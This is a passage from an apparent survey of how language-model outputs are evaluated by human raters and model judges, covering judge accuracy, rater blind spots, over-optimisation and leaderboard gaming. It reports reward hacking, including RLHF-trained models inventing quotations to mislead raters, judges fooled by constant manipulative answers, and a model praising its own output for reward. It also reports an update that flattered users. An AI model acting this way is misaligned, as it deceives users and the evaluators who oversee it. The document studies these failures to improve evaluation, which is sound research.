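Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows how much the choice of raters can matter. She compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, separately with SummEval's experts and crowdworkers, using the same summaries and the same marks from the judge each time.

| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers |
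|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judge agrees reasonably well with the experts but hardly at all with the crowdworkers. A better judge would not have closed this gap, because the experts' marks did not predict the crowdworkers' marks either. When Narayanan moved from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 32 billion, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowdworkers stayed near zero.

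Each crowdworker's marks correlated with the average of the other four at about 0.62, and their combined marks had a reliability of 0.83, so they were not simply guessing. But the system that wrote a summary explained only about 1% of the variation in their marks, no more than would occur by chance, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. The crowdworkers' marks varied more with the news article than with the system, so they were nearly useless for ranking the systems even though they passed the usual test of reliability.

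Narayanan does not explain why the experts and crowdworkers differed. The experts marked the summaries twice and could see each other's first marks during the second round, while the crowdworkers marked them once, anonymously. The difference could come from training, the procedure or both. The data also cannot prove that the experts were right, but their marks are clearly more useful for evaluating which system writes better summaries.

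The same split helps explain the low correlation that Cong and colleagues found for quality. Their main analysis combined the experts and crowdworkers. When they used only the experts, and only judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the one for difficulty stayed at 0.09.

#### Errors that judges and people share

A model judge can be more accurate than even careful human raters. Suppose the better answer is known in every comparison and people choose it 80% of the time. A judge that is always right will agree with them on 80% of comparisons, while a judge that copies all their choices, including the mistakes, will agree on 100%. An evaluator who chooses the judge with the highest agreement will pick the less accurate one.

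*AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a method for deciding whether a judge can replace a human annotator. In its simulations, when the judge and the people tended to make the same errors, the judge gained credit for repeating them. The proposed test was less affected by this than the alternatives, but no test that uses human labels as its reference can completely avoid the problem.

Model judges may plausibly make the same errors as human raters. Raters tend to prefer longer answers and may miss factual errors in a confident one, and many judges were trained on human preferences. Agreement with the intended readers is close to what the evaluator wants to measure when the question is one of taste, such as which of two poems a reader enjoys more. For a factual question, the evaluator needs a reference that does not depend on what raters noticed, such as a calculation, a working program or a source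 that confirms the claim.

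## Answers that neither raters nor judges can easily check

Raters usually prefer a correct answer to a wrong one if they notice the error. They may prefer the wrong answer when spotting the error takes knowledge or time they don't have. A high win rate then shows only that a model's answers look right. Researchers measure how often this happens by checking verdicts on questions with known answers.

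### Imitation models that raters liked

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitation models, with up to 13 billion parameters. Most of the training data came from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

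In a blind comparison, 71 crowdworkers judged imitation models' answers against ChatGPT's on 255 held-out prompts, with three people voting on each pair. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers then gave the models Natural Questions, a test of facts such as who sang a particular song, and ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training of LLaMA | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
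|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 17% | 20% |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's questions and answers about facts | 22% | 27% |

Training on the general conversations made the models sound like ChatGPT but worse at recalling facts. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. One imitation model's answer compared two machine-learning algorithms in ChatGPT's usual format, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but got the differences wrong.

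Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a confident style can hide errors from crowdworkers who lack expertise or time. Their evidence for this is indirect, because the crowdworkers judged overall quality on general prompts, not accuracy on trivia questions. A model could get better at general prompts and worse at trivia without any rater missing an error. The crowdworkers also noticed some real differences in ability, since they gave higher ratings to imitation models built on larger base models. But their ratings did not reflect the models' loss of factual knowledge, and ratings from a GPT-4 judge followed the same trends.

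### Raters misled by wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly measured the errors that human raters missed. They compared models on two tasks before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method used for InstructGPT.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had access to the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

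| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, people's verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. On the reading task, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers cannot explain its results.

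Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented quotations and statistics that raters found more convincing. Raters checked programs with a few simple tests, and some of the trained model's wrong programs passed them all. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the program the model wrote before training failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

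#### The dispute over the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a reply published in ICLR Blogposts, found problems in the training code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the model in training. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the story. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to argue persuasively.

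The reply reports a rerun of the version that used Chatbot Arena votes, with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. With the newer model and shortened stories, accuracy remained close to chance. Wen and colleagues said the missing information was deliberate, because real raters can't read everything either, but their paper had not mentioned it.

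The rerun covered one of the three experiments and did not include human raters. It does not undermine the finding that people with a few minutes to check answers accept many wrong ones if they are well argued, but it weakens the claim that ordinary training produces models that argue this way. The programming result is less affected, since the code cut only about 30% of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on the correct answers misled raters far less often when they were wrong, so the problem came from what the training rewarded.

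### Can model judges recognise a correct answer?

Model judges can miss errors even in problems they are able to solve. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weaker models' answers to 10 mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. In one case, it accepted the wrong working it was shown, although it could solve the same elementary problem when asked separately.

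Telling GPT-4 to reason before giving a verdict reduced the failures from 14 to 6, and supplying a reference answer reduced them to 3. These are large drops, but ten questions are too few to show that the reference answer helped more than the reasoning. An evaluator without a reference answer can ask the judge to write its own solution before it sees the answers it will judge, which at least keeps mistakes in those answers from influencing its solution.

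#### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test of this ability, built from existing questions with known answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The researchers kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a correct answer with a wrong one. Since the same model wrote both, the judge could not rely on differences in style. They also removed answers that an automatic check had marked wrong only because of their format. The test has 350 pairs: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

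A judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and must choose the correct answer both times, though it may call a tie in one of the two orders. A judge that chose at random each time would score 25%, while one with a consistent but arbitrary preference for one of the answers would score 50%. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's score of 50.9% with a simple prompt as no better than random guessing, but this is true only if guessing means having a consistent, arbitrary preference.

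GPT-4o reached 56.6% as a judge when the prompt told it to write its own answer first. The table compares four judges' scores on this prompt with how often the same models solved the questions themselves.

| Model | Chose the correct answer | Solved the question alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.9% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1% | 40.3% |

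Overall, checking was no easier than solving, even though one of the two answers was always correct. The results differed by subject. In mathematics, GPT-4o judged 75.0% of pairs correctly but solved only 58.9% of the questions, while in programming Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of pairs correctly and solved 88.1% of the questions. A program can look sensible and still fail on an unusual input, and a judge that only reads the program cannot run it.

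Judges have since improved a lot. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, from early 2025, scored 80.9% when it reasoned at length and 70.6% when it reasoned briefly. In Norman and colleagues' comparison of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the correct label 96.4% of the time. Their scoring was more lenient (GPT-4o got 66.7% under it), but that explains only part of the gain.

These scores may not carry over to the answers evaluators now need to check. JudgeBench's wrong answers are mistakes GPT-4o made in 2024, and a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to spot. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the pairs instead, its score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Judges also have more trouble with long tasks. *AgentJudgeBench* tests them on 3,808 workflows in which a model uses software tools in several dependent steps. On hard workflows, without a reference, every judge levelled off at 77% to 82%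 accuracy, whatever its size.

#### Disagreements about taste and about facts

When two judges choose different answers, they may disagree about what is true or only about what matters. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these by asking 21 judges for an overall choice and then for comparisons on 87 narrower qualities. In one case, 19 of the judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout answers was better, but all 19 found the same answer more specific.

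The analysis left out two judges with severe position bias. When two of the remaining judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the narrower comparisons. But they agreed only 66.0% of the time on which final answer was more correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. Some of this gap arises because the figures cover only cases where the judges chose different winners, and disagreement about correctness is a common reason for that. Even so, evaluators should not treat every split between judges as a difference in taste.

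### Experts judging professional work

Hiring experts is an obvious remedy for raters who lack knowledge. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this for *GDPval*, an OpenAI test covering 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average.

For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and people. Each comparison took more than an hour. Each model produced three versions of the work for each task, and three experts graded each version, which took about 2,000 hours of expert time per model.

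Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, produced work that the experts rated as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, and the experts preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4%. They praised Claude mainly for layout and formatting, and GPT-5 for accuracy. The grading was not perfectly blind, because some models have recognisable habits, such as Grok sometimes referring to itself by name.

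OpenAI also trained a model judge to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If everybody's mistakes are independent, each expert picks the better piece of work about 82% of the time and the judge about 75%, so the gap in accuracy is about 7 points, compared with 5 points in agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the judge a full substitute for experts.

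The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, no more often than InstructGPT's contractors did on everyday requests. Expertise helps people find errors, but two accountants may still disagree about which of two reports is more useful.

#### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and had evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. Three evaluators judged each project, and the majority decided. They had up to 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average.

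When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators therefore have to decide many more cases than in 2025 in which the work is good enough to be plausible.

This change affects how far we can rely on the evaluators. In 2025 they agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, which *Remote Labor Index* presents as high reliability. But two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on

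$$0.975^2+0.025^2\approx95\%$$

of them without looking at the work. The evaluators were surely not guessing, but the agreement rate gives little evidence that they could recognise the rare success. At a pass rate of 41.3%, chance agreement is only about 52%, so the same 94.4% would be impressive. The index's researchers expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex, and suggest more experienced evaluators and more time.

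#### Experts who write the criteria

Experts can also write a rubric once and have a model judge apply it. Results so far depend on the field. On finance tasks, *FrontierFinance* (2026) found that a detailed rubric raised the correlation between a judge's scores and experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62, but the judge still overrated the models' work. On legal research, *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.72 between the best judges and the majority of experts.

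The legal researchers chose GPT-5.4 as their judge although Gemini 3.1 Pro had slightly higher agreement (0.726 against 0.715). Gemini wrongly failed about three times as many criteria as it wrongly passed, while GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced. The balance matters because an answer has to meet every criterion to pass. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, its accuracy on single criteria will still look high, but a perfect answer with 10 criteria will pass only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

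### When models outperform the available raters

As models improve, fewer people can judge their answers by reading them. Evaluators can use other kinds of evidence, but each works for only some requests.

**Reference answers.** Somebody has to work out the correct answer first, perhaps by spending days on a question that a rater must check in minutes. A judge then only has to decide whether the model's answer matches it, for example whether "one half" is the same as 0.5. Judges still make errors at this step, and *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) argues that these errors quickly become the limiting factor in mathematics tests as models approach a perfect score.

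Suppose a judge catches every wrong answer but also rejects 3% of correct ones. If the model is right 60% of the time, only about 4% of the recorded failures are the judge's mistakes, but that share rises to about 60% if the model is right 98% of the time. *AgentJudgeBench* found that giving judges reference answers sometimes reduced their accuracy, perhaps because a workflow can reach the same goal by different steps.

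**Executable tests.** Running a program shows what it does on the inputs tried, however confusing its code is. The tests need to be thorough, since raters in the programming experiment were misled partly by relying on a few tests of their own. The collection of problems used in that experiment has an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people who had no time limit. But tests can't show that a program is easy to maintain, or that it does what the customer meant if the customer described it badly.

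**Machine-checked proofs.** A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Nobody has to understand the proof, which can be thousands of lines long. A person still needs to check that the statement in the checker's formal language is the intended one. For example, a valid proof of a formal statement that covers only even numbers doesn't settle whether the claim holds for every whole number.

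For other answers, a second model can help the rater by listing possible errors, breaking the task into smaller parts, writing tests or arguing the opposite case. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of these methods did not test them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind raters most need help with.

#### Do explanations help?

The simplest way to help people check an answer is to have the model explain it, but if the answer is wrong, the explanation comes from the same model that made the error. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether explanations help people decide if an answer is right. They chose 40 answers to competition-level mathematics problems, half of them wrong, and recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading. Each student judged eight answers without the model's explanation and eight others with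 it.

The students were right 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it. The difference is four verdicts out of 152, which chance could easily produce, so the study does not show that explanations do harm. It is evidence against a large benefit for people who can work out the problem themselves. Model raters that had to answer without reasoning improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the explanation, which suggests that it mainly helps raters who could not otherwise work out the problem.

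For larger experiments, the researchers used model raters and a score that corrects for how often the model is right. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything is right 90% of the time too. They therefore sorted the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was correct and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. The score is the average accuracy with the explanation over the four groups:

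$$v_{\text{bal}}=\frac{v_{\text{wrong, missed}}+v_{\text{wrong, caught}}+v_{\text{right, rejected}}+v_{\text{right, accepted}}}{4}$$

A rater who accepts everything scores 50%. On this measure, training that made models more accurate did not make their errors easier to spot. For one model, Tulu 3.1 8B, explanations let raters catch 71.7% of the wrong answers they had previously missed on school arithmetic problems. After preference training, the figure fell to 60.2%. This result agrees with Wen and colleagues' findings and does not rely on their disputed training code, though the raters here were models.

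More accurate models also tended to score lower. This may be partly because their remaining mistakes are probably on harder questions. Rewriting the explanations in another style or adding statements of confidence did not help, but adding information from outside the explanation did. In mathematics, the researchers compared an answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointed out any conflicts. For factual questions, they added the results of an external fact-check.

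#### Requests that no check settles

Many instructions have no answer key, test or proof. The experts in *GDPval* considered structure, style, appearance and relevance as well as accuracy. No calculation can decide whether a slide deck, a wedding speech, a short story or a letter of condolence suits its audience. A fact-checker can confirm the couple's names in a wedding speech, but whether the speech is moving depends on the guests.

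Advice is also hard to check because its results can take months or years to appear. A plan for a new business can be judged by whether the business succeeds, but nobody will know that for years, and luck will have played a part. Raters can check the plan's figures and look for gaps in its reasoning, but their overall verdict is a forecast. Similarly, the person who asked for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for their career can say at once which ones appeal, but may need months to find out whether any of them worked.

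## What happens when models are trained or selected to please the evaluator

Researchers usually measure an evaluator's accuracy on ordinary answers, but developers may then use it to pick the best of many answers, to pick the best of several versions of a model, or to supply the scores that training maximises. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator has misjudged it. The more answers there are to choose from, the more likely it is that the top answer scored highest because of a mistake.

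Suppose the quality of a model's answers varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator's score adds a random error of the same size. If both follow a normal distribution, the best-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.5 points above average. Its expected quality is

$$E[q\mid s]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s,$$

where *q* is the quality and *s* the score, both measured from the average, and *σ_q* and *σ_e* are the standard deviations of the quality and the error. The fraction here is one half, so the answer is really only about 1.8 points better than average. The score exaggerates the gain, but a longer search still finds better answers.

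Rare, large errors can reverse the gain. Suppose answer quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the evaluator scores 999 of every 1,000 answers correctly but gives the remaining one, which is worthless, an 11.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

A random check of 300 answers scored by this evaluator would probably find no mistakes. But when the evaluator chooses from 1,000 answers, it picks a worthless one 63% of the time. Researchers call this over-optimisation, meaning that the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure gets worse.

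Reinforcement learning can change a model's output more than choosing from a list of answers can, because its many small adjustments can lead to text that the original model would almost never have written.

### From better summaries to gibberish

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the penalty that keeps a model close to its supervised starting point. They measured how far each summariser had moved by its KL divergence from that starting point. This is the average log ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to the summariser's outputs, and it is zero if the models write alike. Raters then compared each summariser's output with the human-written references.

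With light optimisation against the reward model, raters liked the summaries more. With further optimisation their preference fell, although the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. By the end, higher reward model scores went with summaries that people liked less.

The most heavily optimised summaries are barely English. The summary of one post, by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, describes him as "stubbornly" putting it off, lists the damage to his progress, and includes swearing about his "policy" and a plea for help. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a lost job follow nearly the same formula, including the misspelling "postponees". The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

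The begging may come from a small bias in the reward model. A later reward model of the same size preferred a reference summary with "What should I do?" added at the end about 66% of the time, even on a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice. Such a bias does little harm when few summaries end that way, but training can make nearly all of them end that way.

Choosing the best of *n* summaries moves a model much less. Its KL divergence is

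$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is only 6.6 for the best of 2,048, while the model that wrote the gibberish had reached 250. When the two methods achieved the same average reward, raters found their summaries about equally good, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting point. A limit on KL divergence that works for one method is therefore a poor guide for the other.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later researchers have found the same pattern in many settings. It also affects methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose stand-in reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. After the full training run, the model got 141 of 320 held-out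 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and it corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

### Over-optimisation in AlpacaFarm

Dubois and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in instruction following, using verdicts from three sources: crowdworkers, their 13 simulated raters and a single GPT-4 prompt. Each source supplied the training comparisons and then judged the results. To imitate inconsistent people, they flipped 25% of the simulated raters' verdicts at random during training, but not during evaluation. They then optimised harder by training for more steps or choosing from more answers.

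With crowdworkers, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The simulated raters reproduced this pattern, but with the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates kept rising. GPT-4 also rated choosing the best of 1,024 answers far above reinforcement learning, whereas the crowdworkers ranked reinforcement learning higher. A developer who used the single-prompt simulation to plan training on human feedback would have optimised for much too long.

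Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to variability, which they measured as how often one verdict differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of training verdicts | Variability | Did win rates eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters, with random flips | 0.43 | Yes |
| 13 simulated raters, without flips | 0.26 | No |
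| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

Their explanation is that inconsistent verdicts make the reward model less accurate, and optimisation then exploits its errors. Randomly flipping verdicts mattered more than using a variety of raters. There was no fall with the 13 simulated raters when the flips were removed, but there was one with the single GPT-4 prompt when flips were added. The lowest flip rate that caused a fall was 25%.

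A model judge may also be unable to detect its own errors. If GPT-4 overrates long answers, a reward model trained on its verdicts will too, and a model trained with that reward model will write long answers, which GPT-4 will then overrate. Random flips do not favour any type of answer, so the evaluator can still detect many of the errors they cause. So variability may explain why some of the curves fell, but it does not show that the rising GPT-4 curve reflected real quality.

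To find out, people would have had to judge the GPT-4-trained models at each level of optimisation, but they judged only one, after 30 steps of reinforcement learning. It won 50% of comparisons against the usual baseline, up from 44% before this training, so training on GPT-4's verdicts had improved it in a way people valued. The best model trained on human verdicts won 55%, and one trained on the noisy simulated raters won 43%. The noisy raters therefore imitated over-optimisation better than GPT-4 did, but were worse for training a model to use.

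Choosing the best of 16 answers increased their average length from 278 to 570 characters. Because both the crowdworkers and the simulated raters preferred longer answers, even human raters could miss part of the problem.

### What a model picks up from its judge

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used questions with known answers so they could see errors that the training judge missed. They trained two small models to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned half a point. At their normal settings, judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter, until one accepted only answers it rated at least 98% likely to be correct.

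This judge was slightly uncertain about the capitals of states that no longer exist. It gave Rome a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected the answer. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 12 questions of this type among the 750 training questions, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the former capitals it could name before training, none of which had appeared in the training questions. It still gave the right capital 94% of the time when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

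Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by setting the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand. With a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, the model refused 5% of the new former-state questions when all 12 verdicts were positive and 90% when all were negative.

Strict judges changed which questions the models refused but barely changed how many, so the usual statistics would not have revealed the effect. Models trained with these judges withheld answers they knew on about 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections that made them abstain equally often.

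Other training runs have failed more visibly. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes one in which Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which ended up writing generic text with no content. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic loop for improving an agent raised the agent's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording that the judge rewarded, without making the agent more precise. Refining the judge's prompt did not fix the judge.

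The choice of judge can also determine whether training is worthwhile. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports final scores from 0.296 to 0.339, depending on which judge supplied the rewards. The ready-made model Qwen3-4B scored 0.307. Several judges led to much longer answers, but for one of them, a length penalty kept answers short without lowering the score.

### Leaderboards judged by models

A leaderboard entry can exploit a model judge without any training. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues answered every prompt with the same text, which a human reader would have rejected. They wrote it without using the test prompts, yet it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

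AlpacaEval already corrected for length, but neither that correction nor other leaderboards' style adjustments protect a judge against text written to manipulate it. An organiser can easily detect a model that always gives the same answer. However, the researchers warn that somebody could use a language model to write less obvious versions, and they call for separate measures against cheating. Until a leaderboard has such measures, its organisers need to read some of the answers behind a surprisingly high score.

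### Leaderboards based on votes

Developers can select models to suit Chatbot Arena's visitors, even though those visitors would not vote for meaningless text. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private models on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. When a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, that score reflects luck as well as real differences between the versions.

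To show that luck affects scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model in Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But this does not answer the objection, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one.

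The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' simulation is weak evidence, since they describe its result both as about 100 points from 10 versions and as about 50 points from 20. The result also depends on how much they assumed the versions would differ. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 Elo points. The luckiest of 50 identical models should score about 14 points (2.2 standard errors) too high, or somewhat less if some votes are ties. A difference of this size can still change the order of a crowded leaderboard. In the mid-November 2026 ranking, another 11 points would have moved Claude Fable 5.2 from seventh place to third.

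Fresh votes remove this advantage, because a lucky score drifts back towards the true one, but a developer still gains by choosing a version that visitors really prefer. Two different versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Whether the chosen model is better for other people depends on how closely their needs match those of Arena's visitors.

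The version of a model that raters evaluate can differ from the one released to the public, as happened with Llama 4. According to a statement by Arena, reprinted in Willison (2025), Meta had entered an experimental version customised for human preference and should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly released version to its site.

Developers can also train models on the questions that Arena visitors ask. Singh and colleagues raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% by increasing the share of Arena data in its training from 0% to 70%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge, so the result does not show how much the training would have raised a score based on visitors' votes.

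Arena has adopted part of the remedy. Since September 2025, if a model was previously tested under a code name, its score has been marked as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. Singh and colleagues also asked for a fixed limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and for publication of every score. Under its April 2026 rules, Arena still lets companies test several versions, tells only the company how an unreleased version scored, and shares conversations from these tests to help improve the model.

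### The flattering GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the buttons.

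Before the release, the automatic tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but nobody had a specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

Such trials partly measured success with the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the update had added to training, so the result could mislead even though the trial met two common conditions for a fair test, new users and real conversations. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, adding more users would have made the result more precise but no less misleading. The experts had fewer observations but judged the model against a written description of how it should behave. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns like theirs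 even when user tests look good, and it is adding tests for flattery.

### Separating the final evaluator from training

**New raters** guard against the quirks of individual raters, but not against tastes that raters share. They help more if they also compare the trained model's latest answers, because the reward model can then be retrained on answers it misjudged. For example, raters who see the gibberish summaries will mark them down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites research in which retraining on new feedback slowed over-optimisation, though each round helped less than the one before.

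Scoring with a different judge can show whether a gain depends on the judge that guided it. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a research agent whose developers used one family of judges to improve its prompt. On 12 held-out tasks, the gain was 0.069 when scored by those judges and 0.129 when scored by Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company. This is good evidence that the gain was not limited to the original judges, although 12 tasks are too few to estimate its size well.

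*Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026) separates training from evaluation more fully. It used a Qwen judge to train a job-search system, then a Llama judge with a different rubric to evaluate the system on profiles from other countries. This protects against mistakes in the training rubric as well as in the judge.

Judges from different companies can make the same mistakes. When one of Yue and Vance's judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Training with a majority vote of five judges still made the two models refuse to answer questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether a trick that fools one judge on a panel also fools the others, instead of relying on their agreement.

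**Fresh prompts** reveal what a model has merely memorised. When Yue and Vance's judges graded models they had trained, they accepted wrong answers to training questions 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but only 3 points more often on new questions. Habits that do not depend on a particular question still carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the models wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs. New prompts would also have missed the lost capitals unless they included enough questions about former states and the scores for those questions were reported separately.

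**Measures outside the judge's control** include answer keys, programs that check facts or formats, and expert reviews. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found that its model could earn reward by praising its own output, so it based part of the reward on a rule-based check that such praise could not affect. Such a check makes training safer, but once it is part of the reward, the developer needs another measure for the final test.

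Even a separate evaluator loses its independence if developers consult it repeatedly. If they test 20 equally good versions on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and keep the one with the highest win rate, that rate will be about 3 percentage points too high, assuming independent errors. This happens even if no version was trained on the judge's verdicts. Testing the chosen version once more on prompts not used to choose it removes this inflation.

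## What each method costs, and how to combine them

One verdict on a pair of answers can cost less than a tenth of a cent from a model judge or more than $50 from a human professional. Evaluators on a budget can afford many model verdicts of uncertain validity or a few human verdicts that they trust more. They can also buy some of each and use the human verdicts to correct the model's.

### The price of human verdicts

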